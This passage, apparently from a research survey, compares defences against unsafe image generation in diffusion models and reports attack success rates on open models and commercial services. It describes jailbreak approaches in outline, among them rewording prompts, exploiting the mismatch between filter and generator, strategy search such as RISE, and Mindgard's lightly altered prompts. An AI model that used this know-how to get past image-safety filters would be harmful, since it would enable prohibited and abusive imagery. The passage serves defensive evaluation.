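A sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences. It consists of an encoder E, which turns a into a long list of features z, most of them zero, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the original from the list:

z = E(a), â = D(z)

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and the λ term keeps the list sparse. The team trained the autoencoder on six I2P categories, then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder on a small set of sexual prompts. This tests whether features learned from some harms can be reused for another.

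Before training, a scoring rule ranks the possible places to intervene. A place scores higher if the differences there match both the name of the harm and the content of the picture, and if steering there has a steady effect. It scores lower if steering there requires more computation.

During generation, SafeDIG changes the activation in one of two ways. Blend moves it towards the autoencoder's reconstruction:

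a′ = (1 − β)a + βâ

Repel moves it away from â(harm), a reconstruction that uses only the features marked as harmful:

a′ = a − γ(â(harm) − a)

The strengths β and γ are usually modest, and the default for FLUX.1 Dev is 0.2.

Two details of the design are puzzling. The autoencoder is trained on differences between two prompts, but a user supplies only one, so during generation it receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Repel also changes harmless activations. Its formula expands to a′ = (1 + γ)a − γâ(harm), so if γ is 0.2 and no harmful feature is active, it enlarges the activation by about 20 percent. The team caps the size of the change, which should limit the damage.

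The table gives the overall results on I2P. Each cell shows the prompt-level ASR and then the image-level ASR, in percent.

| Method | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.97, 24.74 | 77.79, 45.71 |
| SAFREE | 61.34, 30.06 | 67.00, 36.76 |
| SAeUron | 57.31, 21.02 | 84.11, 39.64 |
| EraseDiff | 53.81, 23.66 | 75.30, 45.05 |
| ESD | 58.47, 23.05 | 64.81, 35.90 |
| SafeDIG | 38.01, 11.51 | 55.36, 25.69 |

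SafeDIG is the best of these, and on FLUX.1 Dev it halves the share of flagged images. The gains there vary by category, with the prompt-level rate falling by almost 23 points for illegal activity, from 55.26 to 32.43 percent, but by less than 6 for hate. Even with the defence, more than a third of prompts on FLUX.1 Dev and more than half on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gave at least one flagged image in ten. The classifiers Q16 and NudeNet flagged the images, so some of these flags are false alarms.

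It is less clear that steering caused the improvement. In one experiment, the team removed the autoencoder and kept only the step that chooses where to intervene. That step alone shouldn't alter any picture, yet the overall rates on FLUX.1 Dev fell to 46.46 and 16.86 percent. When the team instead removed the choosing step and ran the autoencoder at a fixed point, the best rates were 54.28 and 18.93 percent, so the prompt-level rate didn't improve.

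One possible explanation is a rule, mentioned in an appendix, that compares the prompt with a list of unsafe concepts and then allows, cleans or drops it. If the rule was active, nearly half of SafeDIG's prompt-level gain could come from a kind of prompt filter, the defence that rewording targets most directly.

Xue and colleagues call SafeDIG low-overhead but don't report how long it takes per image. The autoencoders take few resources to train, with at most 900 stored activations for each point in the network. The full set of experiments took one to three months on GPU clusters.

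### Early, middle or late

Xue and colleagues also used the autoencoder alone to compare three places in FLUX.1 Dev: the text encoder, a double-stream block and a single-stream block near the output. The table again gives prompt-level, then image-level ASR. For the MMA-Diffusion column, the team used separate versions adapted with prompts from that dataset.

| Place | I2P, sexual | I2P, overall | MMA-Diffusion |
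|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.56, 16.49 | 53.97, 24.74 | 46.34, 15.49 |
| Text encoder | 44.67, 12.94 | 56.03, 20.51 | 55.16, 16.51 |
| Double-stream block | 43.44, 11.79 | 54.28, 18.93 | 52.05, 13.32 |
| Single-stream block | 46.78, 14.69 | 60.11, 24.40 | 57.49, 16.80 |

The double-stream block gave the best results in every column among the steered versions, but its lead over the text encoder was small. When the team adapted the decoder to violence instead of sexual content, the double-stream block stayed narrowly ahead in both overall rates and in the prompt-level rate for violence (51.54 percent against 53.78). The text encoder did slightly better in the image-level rate for violence (17.69 percent against 17.90).

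The evidence against steering late is stronger. When the team adapted the single-stream version to violence, the prompt-level rate for violence rose from 51.96 to 70.59 percent. A safety direction this close to the output is hard to separate from texture and layout, and changing it can apparently increase the harmful content it was meant to reduce.

"Late" here means the last block. FLUX.1 Dev has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream ones, and the team steered the last of each kind, so they tested nothing between the 19th block and the 57th. Using a different method, Zhang and colleagues found that the parts of FLUX most responsive to the word "nude" lie mainly between the 6th and 27th blocks. That range includes the 19th block and ends well before the 57th, which supports the preference for the middle but suggests that early single-stream blocks might work too.

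For the MMA-Diffusion column, Xue and colleagues appear to have used the plain requests behind the optimised attacks, as in their tests of undefended models. The column therefore shows how steering handles blunt sexual requests, although they describe it as a test against attacks. The prompt-level rate rose by between 6 and 11 points with steering at all three places, a failure that Xue and colleagues play down by emphasising image-level rates. Only steering at the double-stream block reduced the share of flagged images, from 15.49 to 13.32 percent. They didn't report results for the full SafeDIG method on these prompts.

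Zhang and colleagues seem to have used the optimised attacks, because their keyword filter stopped none of the harmful output from their 1,000 prompts. The filter used a word list from MMA-Diffusion's developers, and blunt requests would have triggered it. The "MMA" results in the two papers therefore concern different kinds of prompt.

### Following a word through the attention heads

Zhang and colleagues' defence, AHV-D&S, represents each word in the prompt by how strongly the image patches attend to it. FLUX.1 Dev has 1,368 attention heads, 24 in each block. For each head, AHV-D&S averages the attention to the word over the 5 percent of patches that attend to it most. The resulting 1,368 numbers form the word's attention head vector.

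Most of the numbers are close to zero. In tests with 1,500 prompts covering 100 kinds of object, the most responsive 5 percent of heads accounted for 78.2 percent of the total response. A simple classifier could identify the object from the vectors with 98.7 percent accuracy. In an example with the word "nude", blocking the word in the top 5 percent of heads removed the nudity, while blocking it in the least responsive 99 percent did not.

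To score a word, the program compares its vector, v, with stored vectors for risky and safe concepts:

φ = cos(v, v(risky)) − max cos(v, v(safe))

A positive φ means that the picture is using the word more as it would use a risky concept than as it would use any of the safe ones. The program then lowers the word's attention scores, M, before the softmax turns them into weights:

M′ = M − α · max(0, φ)

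At the default strength, α = 50, the score of a word with φ = 0.1 drops by 5. Its weight relative to an untouched word shrinks by a factor of e⁵, to less than 1 percent of what it was.

Each word of an indirect prompt may score too low to trigger this, so the method reduces the influence of the safe comparison in heads that respond especially strongly to the risky concept. At the highest strength tested, detected nudity on explicit prompts fell to 29.7 percent of its original level with this adjustment and to 56.8 percent without it.

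This should make the defence less dependent on vocabulary than a word list or an altered encoder. "Pedals" could get a different vector in a picture of a piano than in a picture of a bicycle. But the method still has to find a word to suppress. In the courier scene, "coasts", "feet still", "trouser leg" and "bell" together suggest a bicycle, but perhaps none of them attracts the attention that "bicycle" would.

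In the main results, on 100 explicit prompts, 45.9 percent of the original body-part detections remained with AHV-D&S, compared with 61.3 percent for EraseAnything and 94.6 percent for ESD. The published percentages are consistent with 111 original detections, of which 49 were of bellies, armpits or feet. Detections of other body parts fell from 62 to 24, so the defence looks slightly better without those doubtful categories. Three people also rated the pictures from 1 (not sexual) to 5 (clearly explicit), and the average rating fell from 3.70 to 2.39.

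Against collections of adversarial prompts, the share of detected nudity that remained was:

| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 97.1% | 32.2% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| SAFREE | 85.0% | 110.2% | 135.5% | 90.9% |
| UCE | 54.0% | 107.7% | 39.2% | 77.2% |
| EraseAnything | 71.5% | 102.5% | 36.1% | 75.0% |
| AHV-D&S | 40.9% | 69.2% | 28.3% | 59.1% |

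AHV-D&S beat the other methods that act inside the model on all four prompt sets, but a keyword filter did far better on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts contain many explicit words. A developer could use both. None of the sets consists of fluent rewrites by a language model, so AHV-D&S remains untested against this kind of semantic attack, even though Zhang and colleagues cite prompts made of individually ambiguous words as their reason for developing it.

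AHV-D&S also reduced detections of blood to 33.4 percent of the original level and of drugs to 22.7 percent. On Qwen-Image, it reduced nudity to 38.0 percent of the original level. The defence changed ordinary pictures little, but it increased the time per image from 5.8 to 8.2 seconds on an NVIDIA A800.

### Rotating the unsafe part

SafeRoPE, published in April 2026, modifies the query and key vectors that attention compares. FLUX rotates these vectors to encode each token's position. It gives all text tokens position zero because T5 has already encoded their order. Yang and colleagues noticed that randomly changing these positions mostly preserved the images from simple, harmless prompts but degraded nudity, violence and some artistic styles. Rotation can therefore disrupt a concept, but random rotation also risks damaging the images from complex harmless prompts.

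For a more targeted version, they collected the query and key vectors of unsafe subject phrases in every attention head, and found the few directions that these vectors share. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the risk score of a query vector q is

r = ‖Uᵀq‖² / ‖q‖²

This is the share of the vector that lies along the unsafe directions, the same ratio that shows how much of a prompt an altered encoder would remove. The method uses only heads in which high scores are much more common for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. There it rotates the unsafe part and leaves the rest alone:

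q′ = U exp(rA) Uᵀq + (I − UUᵀ)q

Training sets the small matrix A, whose form guarantees a pure rotation that leaves the vector's length unchanged. The rotation grows from almost nothing when r is near 0 to full strength as r approaches 1. The training objective pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on unsafe prompts and keeps them close on ordinary captions.

| FLUX.1 Dev with | I2P | Unsafe-1K |
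|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.3% | 38.8% |
| Random rotation | 8.9% | 35.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 8.2% | 21.2% |
| EraseAnything | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| ESD | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| SafeRoPE | 7.0% | 15.4% |

On I2P, SafeRoPE beats EraseAnything by about four images out of 854, and random rotation alone achieved two fifths of SafeRoPE's improvement. The improvement on Unsafe-1K is much larger, but SafeRoPE's developers built that set and drew the method's training prompts from it. The prompts in Unsafe-1K combine an explicit subject with style words and a setting, so the attention heads can still detect the unsafe phrase. A look-alike prompt has no such phrase, and its vectors might have only a small component along the unsafe directions.

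The team also reports a fall from 68.1 to 15.5 percent for bloody images, but no whole number of the 99 test prompts gives 68.1 percent, so this figure may be an average similarity score. SafeRoPE trains only small matrices and leaves the model's billions of weights unchanged. Rotations learned on FLUX.1 Dev also cut the I2P rate on FLUX.1 schnell, from 6.9 to 5.1 percent. The main experiments don't include the time per image.

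SafeRoPE left 68 percent of the original nudity on I2P and AHV-D&S left 40.9 percent. This doesn't show that AHV-D&S is better, because ESD's results alone differed by more than that between two sets of tests. ESD left 89 percent in the tests by Yang and colleagues and 51.8 percent in those by Zhang and colleagues.

### Repairing the picture as it forms

Late in the denoising process, *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) decodes the unfinished latent into an ordinary image and passes it to an auditor, a network trained on 82,000 labelled images. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, generation continues. If it detects nudity or violence, it marks the area, and a second model paints five possible repairs.

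The program scores each repair with

u = max(0, S − S₀ − 0.01) · [P ≥ τ(P)] · [F ≥ τ(F)] · B

S is the safety of the repaired image, and S₀ is the safety of the original. P measures visual quality, F how well the image fits the prompt, and B how well the repair blends in. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The program puts the best repair back into the latent, and the model finishes generating the image.

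If every repair scores 0, the program keeps the original picture, including the harmful part. A developer who cared more about safety than about delivering a picture could block the image instead. In a small test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the usual five candidates, the program rejected more than a third of its repair attempts.

Training the repair model was difficult. Early versions satisfied the training objective by filling the marked area with blue patches or smearing it. After the team penalised large distortions, the model learned to paint clothing.

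Coherent shapes usually appear only after 70 to 80 percent of the denoising, so the recommended setting is for the auditor to check only the last two steps. Earlier repairs are also less likely to last. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes partly overrode them and left blurred areas.

The published success rates fell for every attack, but unevenly:

| Model and attack | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
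|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL, MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1 Dev, SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1 Dev, MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |

Dhoot and colleagues copied the rates without GuardPaint from JailbreakDiffBench, where Jin and colleagues ran 400 prompts per attack against models with filters. None of the rates with GuardPaint corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 400, so they come from a different sample and perhaps a different set-up. This makes the drop from 8.25 to 6.99 percent on FLUX.1 Dev too small to trust.

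GuardPaint is by far the slowest of these defences when it intervenes. Adversarial prompts took an average of 32 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 136 seconds on FLUX.1 Dev, measured on ten prompts. For a harmless picture, it adds only the decoding and a quick check at each audited step.

### Is the picture harder to disguise than the prompt?

Rewording a prompt can't directly fool GuardPaint's auditor, because the part that flags unsafe content receives only the image. If a plain request, a description of the parts and a scene with a courier all produce the same bicycle, the auditor receives the same image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GuardPaint reduced attack success by about three quarters both for DACA, which uses a language model to rewrite the request fluently, and for SneakyPrompt, which searches for replacement words. These results fit that reasoning but support it only weakly, because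 the samples were mismatched.

The prompt still has an indirect influence because it also sets the style. Dhoot and colleagues labelled nudity in classical art as safe in the auditor's training images. That policy may be reasonable for some uses, but an attacker may be able to get nudity past the auditor by rewording a request to ask for a marble statue or an old painting.

The auditor also missed 22 percent of the nudity and 11 percent of the violence in held-out images, judged against labels from another AI model. It has no category for hate, and a harmless photograph with a cruel caption would pass.

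After the alarm, the attacker's prompt again affects the result. The repair model receives it, the repaired picture must fit it to pass the scoring test, and the image model continues to follow it after the repair. If the prompt is openly explicit, a safe repair fits it badly and may fail the test. A disguised request should be easier to repair, since its literal meaning is harmless and a safe picture can match it well. If so, GuardPaint would work better against semantic attacks than against openly explicit prompts, but Dhoot and colleagues didn't compare the two.

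The argument for checking the image applies equally to an ordinary image filter, which also ignores the prompt and needs much less computation. An auditor that checks only the last two steps is checking a nearly finished image. Showing that GuardPaint makes a system safer would require comparing it with the same auditor placed after generation and allowed to block images. Without that comparison, GuardPaint's clearest advantage is that the user gets a usable image where a filter would have returned none.

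## How complete image services hold up

GuardPaint and the other methods described so far each act at one point between prompt and picture. A hosted service can apply safeguards at several points, and its users can't remove them. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, DALL·E 3, OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 all combine a classifier that rejects unsafe prompts, a generator trained to avoid prohibited images, and a check of the finished picture. Malwarebytes, a security company, summarises OpenAI's safety documentation as describing a similar system, in which text classifiers are meant to block harmful requests before generation and a reasoning model evaluates the output before the user sees it.

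### Three layers in a row

An attack has to get past every layer. Let a be the share of attack prompts that pass the prompt filter, g the share of those prompts that lead to a harmful image, and m the share of those harmful images that the image filter misses. Then

ASR = a · g · m

If each share is 30 percent, the attack success rate (ASR) is 2.7 percent. But g and m apply only to attempts that got past the earlier layers, and those attempts aren't a random sample. An image filter that misses 30 percent of harmful images in general might miss nearly all of those in an unusual style. Attackers look for prompts on which all the layers fail together, so multiplying separately measured rates tends to make a service look safer than it is.

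Results from commercial services are also hard to interpret. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the services' pipelines as undisclosed, built in several stages and frequently updated. When GPT-Image-2 returns nothing, an outsider often can't tell whether the prompt filter, the generator or the image filter was responsible. OpenAI and Google also haven't fully disclosed the architecture of their generators. A low attack success rate on either company's service therefore doesn't by itself show that diffusion transformers resist rewording. To test that, researchers need pipelines whose parts they chose themselves.

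### Harmful requests caught and harmless ones refused

Jin and colleagues tested prompt filters on 5,750 harmful or adversarial prompts and 10,000 harmless ones that real users wrote. The table gives percentages.

| Prompt filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Text Moderation | 32.4 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8 | 0.1 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5 | 2.2 |
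| Google Text Moderation | 75.9 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 76.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 86.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 54.8 |

When harmful requests are rare, stricter filters can refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 10 in every 1,000 requests were harmful, GPT-4o-mini would catch about eight of them and refuse about 136 harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service would catch about four and refuse one or two harmless ones.

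GPT-4o may raise false alarms partly because it applies a broad definition of harm. It caught 88 percent of the prompts that infringed copyright, compared with 5 percent for OpenAI's moderation service. People often name artists or film characters in image prompts, and a filter this sensitive to copyright would probably flag many of them. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-4o's instructions nearly halved the false alarms but lowered its detection rate by four points.

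OpenAI's moderation service missed more than half of the harmful prompts because its default threshold is high, and a lower one would catch far more. Its scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well. If one of each is picked at random, the harmful prompt scores higher 93 percent of the time, the best result among the filters tested. On images, the same measure is 50 percent, which is no better than chance, and the service caught only 4 percent of harmful pictures. This is an average over many kinds of harm, and the service may do much better on sexual images alone.

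Other image filters did better. Azure's caught 21 percent and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless pictures. Multihead Detector, which classifies CLIP's representation of the image, caught 54 percent and wrongly flagged 4 percent. It took a fifth of a second per image, while Llava Guard, a vision-language model, took almost 13 seconds.

Jin and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini and Multihead Detector as the two filters in their test of five attacks on seven open models. No attack succeeded more than 8.25 percent of the time on any model. Averaged over the five attacks, the human-verified success rates were between 3.75 and 5 percent for all seven models, with SDXL lowest and FLUX.1 Dev second lowest. These rates hardly support the paper's description of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as generally more vulnerable than newer models. With these two filters in place, the choice between a U-Net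 and a diffusion transformer made little difference.

The comparison also doesn't include unaltered requests, so it is unclear how much the attacks added. In the eight harm categories in this test, GPT-4o-mini missed an average of 17 percent of harmful prompts, and Multihead Detector missed 46 percent of harmful images. If these errors were independent and the generator drew whatever the prompt asked for, unaltered requests would succeed about 8 percent of the time, as often as the best attack. Real generators don't always comply, so the true rate is probably lower.

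### When the filter and the generator disagree

A prompt filter turns a sentence into a decision, while a text encoder turns it into vectors that guide a picture. Developers train the two on different data for different purposes. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. Let A(filter) and A(generator) measure how recognisable a concept c is to each component. An ideal attack changes the prompt p into p′ so that

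A(filter)(p′, c) ≪ A(filter)(p, c)

A(generator)(p′, c) ≈ A(generator)(p, c)

The filter and the text encoder can interpret the same prompt differently. They often divide text using different vocabularies, so the encoder may still extract some meaning from an unfamiliar spelling that the filter doesn't recognize. Filters based on large language models can also take account of negation and intent, while CLIP responds largely to which words are present. Such a filter would correctly interpret "a street without bicycles" as excluding bicycles, but a CLIP-based model is likely to draw them anyway.

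That second explanation depends on CLIP's weaknesses, which a better encoder should reduce. But a better encoder can also create the opposite mismatch. If it can interpret a roundabout description of a bicycle and a small, fast filter can't, the filter will pass the prompt and the generator will draw the bicycle. To close the gap, a service therefore has to improve its filter as well as its encoder.

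Li and colleagues built an attack around this mismatch. It prepares prompts using public stand-ins for the filter and the encoder and contacts the target only once the prompts are finished, so an operator sees no series of failed attempts. They tested it with 150 prompts, 120 of them for adult content, on six pipelines that combined two prompt filters with three generators. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of four images was flagged, first by MHSC, a CLIP-based classifier, and then by Q16.

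| Generator | Behind a DistilBERT classifier | Behind ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50.0, 53.3 | 32.0, 32.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 35.3, 36.0 | 25.3, 22.7 |
| SDXL | 18.7, 32.7 | 14.0, 22.7 |

The averages are 29.2 and 33.3 percent. The best earlier attack, a version of PGJ, averaged about 21 percent with either judge. These rates are much higher than those of Jin and colleagues, partly because the six pipelines have no image filter, so a prompt only had to get past the first two layers.

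Of the prompts that passed the filter, about two thirds made Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce an image that MHSC flagged, compared with half for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a quarter for SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the only transformer of the three, falls between the two U-Nets, so this experiment doesn't show an advantage for either architecture.

The filters' results differed sharply. ShieldGemma, a language model trained for moderation, was easier to get past than the classifier for two of the six attacks, although Li and colleagues call it consistently harder. The table shows the percentage of prompts each filter let through.

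| Attack | DistilBERT classifier | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 2.7 | 32.0 |
| U3-Attack | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| DACA | 34.0 | 59.3 |
| PGJ | 60.7 | 37.3 |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 75.3 | 49.3 |

The classifier caught nearly all of MMA-Diffusion's meaningless strings, while ShieldGemma let a third of them through but did better against PGJ's fluent substitutions. Running both filters should therefore stop more attacks than running either alone. Li and colleagues found that prompts prepared against only one kind of filter did well against that kind and poorly against the other. Their full attack prepared prompts against both kinds, so combining two different filters would help a service only until attackers did the same.

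The team recommends designing the filter and generator together, for example by making their representations of text more similar. SafeGuider takes a step in that direction by checking the text encoder's own vectors for unsafe prompts. This type of filter shares the encoder's vocabulary, so a vocabulary mismatch can't make it miss a word the encoder recognises, but it could still pass a look-alike prompt.

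Li and colleagues also tested GPT-Image-2, which accepted 93 percent of their attack's prompts. The MHSC classifier flagged at least one of four images for 26.7 percent of prompts, and the Q16 classifier did so for 40.0 percent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 45 prompts, which would mean 12 and 18 successes. The best earlier attacks would then have only three fewer successes by one classifier and two fewer by the other.

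Some of those successes are probably false alarms. With Q16 as the judge, SneakyPrompt's rate rises from 4.4 percent with one image per prompt to 33.3 percent with four. Four images should at most quadruple the rate, even if every flagged image came from a different prompt. Chance can explain the excess because there were so few prompts, but most of the successful prompts must have had only one flagged image. This fits occasional mistakes by the judge better than prompts that reliably work.

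### Moving the moderation threshold

Many filters give a score, and the operator decides how high a score to tolerate. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how much this choice matters on their local FLUX.2 testbed. They changed only the threshold at which OpenAI's moderation service blocked finished images for sexual content. The loose setting blocked images that scored above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the strict setting blocked those that scored above 0.05.

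The attackers were the team's versions of Curiosity and FGPI. The table adds their results under strict moderation to the loose-setting rates from the team's rescoring. Results are given as the percentage of images that Gemini classified as violations.

| Attacker | Trained and tested on loose | Trained on loose, tested on strict | Trained and tested on strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI-style, original reward | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
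| FGPI-style, calibrated reward | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity, calibrated reward | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator was the same throughout, so the drop in the middle column comes from the filter alone. An attacker trained at the loose setting is rewarded for an image that scores 0.4 and gets no extra reward for one that scores 0.04. When the limit moves to 0.05, the filter may block everything the attacker has learned to produce.

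Training at the strict setting failed for another reason. These attackers learn from their successes, and they had almost none at that setting. The few successes the FGPI-style method found came mostly from the human-written examples supplied at the start.

The same happened with JANUS, which had led the earlier comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The team's own implementation worked at the loose setting but failed at the strict one, and on DALL·E 3, with all three sets of starting prompts they tried. JANUS's developers hadn't released their code or starting prompts, so the original might do better.

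A strict threshold does not stop every attack. RISE, the team's own attack, succeeded with 2.87 percent of prompts in small runs on the local testbed, apparently at the strict setting. The zero success rates therefore apply to attackers that need frequent successes to learn, and other attackers may do better.

The experiment measured attacks but didn't count the harmless pictures that a limit of 0.05 would refuse, which might include beach photographs, medical drawings and classical nudes. The nearest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues' test of OpenAI's moderation service, which blocked 0.3 percent of harmless images and missed 96 percent of harmful ones. Its limit was presumably far looser, so the false alarm rate at 0.05 must be at least 0.3 percent. That rate would largely determine whether a public service could use the setting.

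Some commercial services give customers a similar choice. OpenAI's API offers two moderation levels for its GPT-Image models, the default "auto" and the much more permissive "low". Any attack success rate for these models depends on which level the researchers used.

### Changing the prompt after an unsafe picture

When the image filter flags a picture, a service can refuse the request or try again with a different prompt. In *DiSCO*, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) propose a way to retry without access to the model's internals. If the first picture is unsafe, their program adds words to the end of the user's prompt until the system generates a safer one.

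To prepare, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures from the system. The program then scores each extended prompt by drawing a rough picture and comparing it with samples from both sets:

J = (1 − λ) · (average similarity to the safe pictures) − λ · (average similarity to the unsafe pictures)

CLIP supplies the similarities, and λ is normally 0.5. A language model first generates four candidates for the next word or word piece. In each of the next 11 rounds, it generates four continuations for each of the four best prompts so far. That makes 4 + 11 × 16 = 180 trial pictures, each drawn in 4 denoising steps. The total is 720 steps, about the same as for 14 pictures at 50 steps each. An operator could reduce this computation by storing repaired prompts for reuse.

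The team tested four models without added defences, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four defences. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over four attacks, in percent.

| System | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1 | 46.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7 | 28.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9 | 9.8 |
| FLUX | 40.7 | 22.1 |
| 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion | 40.7 | 23.0 |
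| 1.4 with SAFREE | 28.3 | 12.6 |
| 1.4 with RECE | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| 1.4 with ESD | 11.7 | 4.8 |

Across all eight systems, the average fell from 32.9 to 18.8 percent. The relative reduction was 52.5 percent on defended systems and 37.3 percent on undefended ones, so the method seems to work best where another defence has already reduced the number of failures. Ring-A-Bell remained the hardest attack to repair. On FLUX, it succeeded 93.7 percent of the time before repair and 63.9 percent afterwards, which is further evidence against the claim that the attack transfers poorly to diffusion transformers.

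However, NudeNet both triggers the repair and measures its success. A service that already runs NudeNet could bring its ASR on this measure to zero by withholding every flagged picture. The advantage of repair, as with GuardPaint, is that the user receives a picture instead of a refusal. This could make a strict threshold more tolerable, since someone whose beach photograph was wrongly flagged would receive another version of it.

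The search also contributes less than the main results suggest. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues took 340 prompts whose first pictures NudeNet had flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the program added random suffixes without any search, 73.2 percent still produced flagged pictures, compared with 63.1 percent for the full method. About 27 of the 37 points of improvement came from adding words and drawing again, and only 10 came from the search with its 180 trial pictures. Comparing the pictures with safe examples alone did no better than random suffixes, and almost all of the search's benefit came from moving away from the unsafe examples.

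The four attacks in the main test optimise words or tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tried 181 explicit prompts written by GPT-4, which are fluent but don't disguise the unsafe content. The method lowered the ASR from 35.4 to 19.2 percent on FLUX, but only from 8.3 to 7.9 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. Like GuardPaint, it should in principle also work against disguised prompts, but it can't help when the detector misses the first unsafe picture.

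When the team applied the method to harmless captions, the images matched the captions less closely, and CLIPScore fell by about 5 percent. In normal use, the program would leave most such prompts unchanged. The added words sometimes introduce subjects that were common in the training data, such as the Minions.

### Human-verified rates on commercial services

Kharlapenko and colleagues provide the most carefully checked attack success rates for current commercial services. Their attack, RISE, uses 2,500 images per service to search for prompt-writing strategies, then 1,500 to apply the best five to new scenes. A prompt succeeds if at least one of its three images shows explicit nudity. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts as judged by Gemini, followed by the percentage as judged by people.

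| Service | Search phase | Reuse phase |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84, 5.16 | 24.44, 13.33 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28, 5.72 | 15.80, 9.47 |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 2.32, 1.52 | 5.06, 3.27 |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10, 40.1 | not tested |

These rates measure how often an attack succeeded after learning from thousands of attempts, not how likely an ordinary user is to come across such a picture. On GPT-Image-2, about one prompt in 31 succeeded, or one success for every 92 images. That is slow but feasible for anyone who can keep sending requests, so the operator's ability to notice repeated failures and close accounts matters as much as its filters.

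Prompts that others had prepared for open models succeeded much less often. The team tried 2,048 prompts released with *DREAM*, and Gemini classified 0.8 percent as successful on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2.

Li and colleagues' 26.7 percent on GPT-Image-2 may differ from RISE's 3.27 percent because they used an automatic judge, four images instead of three, and a small sample that may have included other harms. Their result suggests that moderation accepts many attack prompts, but it is weak evidence that a quarter of those prompts lead to images that people would call violations.

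For harms other than nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't have people check every success. In most cases they multiplied Gemini's rate by its precision on a labelled sample from the same service:

adjusted rate = (rate according to Gemini) × (precision)

The nudity results can be used to check this shortcut. With the precision the team measured for nudity, the shortcut gives rates of 16.4 percent for DALL·E 3, 8.8 percent for Nano Banana 2 and 3.4 percent for GPT-Image-2. The human-verified rates are 13.3, 9.5 and 3.3 percent, so the shortcut is good enough for rough comparisons.

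| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, verified by people | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Hate | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

The ranking of the three services depends on the type of harm. DALL·E 3 is the weakest against nudity but by far the strongest against self-injury, where human review of the flagged images confirmed a success rate of only 0.9 percent. Nano Banana 2 is weak against self-injury prompts, which succeeded almost half the time. GPT-Image-2 looks very robust when tested only on nudity, but hate prompts succeeded more than nine times as often. Most alignment research on open models concentrates on nudity, and these results give little reason to expect its conclusions to apply to other harms.

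Some of the smaller differences may not be real. The precision estimates for hate and suicide on the two newer services rely on a single annotator. For self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, the open Qwen model that usually wrote the prompts found too few violations, so the team replaced it with GPT-4.1. The low rates there therefore come from a different attacker, though probably not a weak one. The adjustment also removes false alarms without adding back the violations that Gemini missed. On DALL·E 3, Gemini found only 37 percent of the explicit suicide images in the labelled sample, so the true rate could be well above 10 percent.

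The team says that it coordinates with the affected companies before publishing.

### The Mindgard case

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had obtained prohibited images from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, without an automated search. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) relays the main findings. Mindgard made small, innocent-looking changes to simple prompts meant to produce funny pictures, and ChatGPT responded with images that included depictions of sexual violence and gruesome crime scenes. The researchers also warned that people could misuse the model to make sexual deepfakes of real people.

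According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), the prompt was a modified version of a widely known template and didn't directly ask for violent or sexual content. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor of computer science at Lancaster University, was especially concerned that the model added such content by itself.

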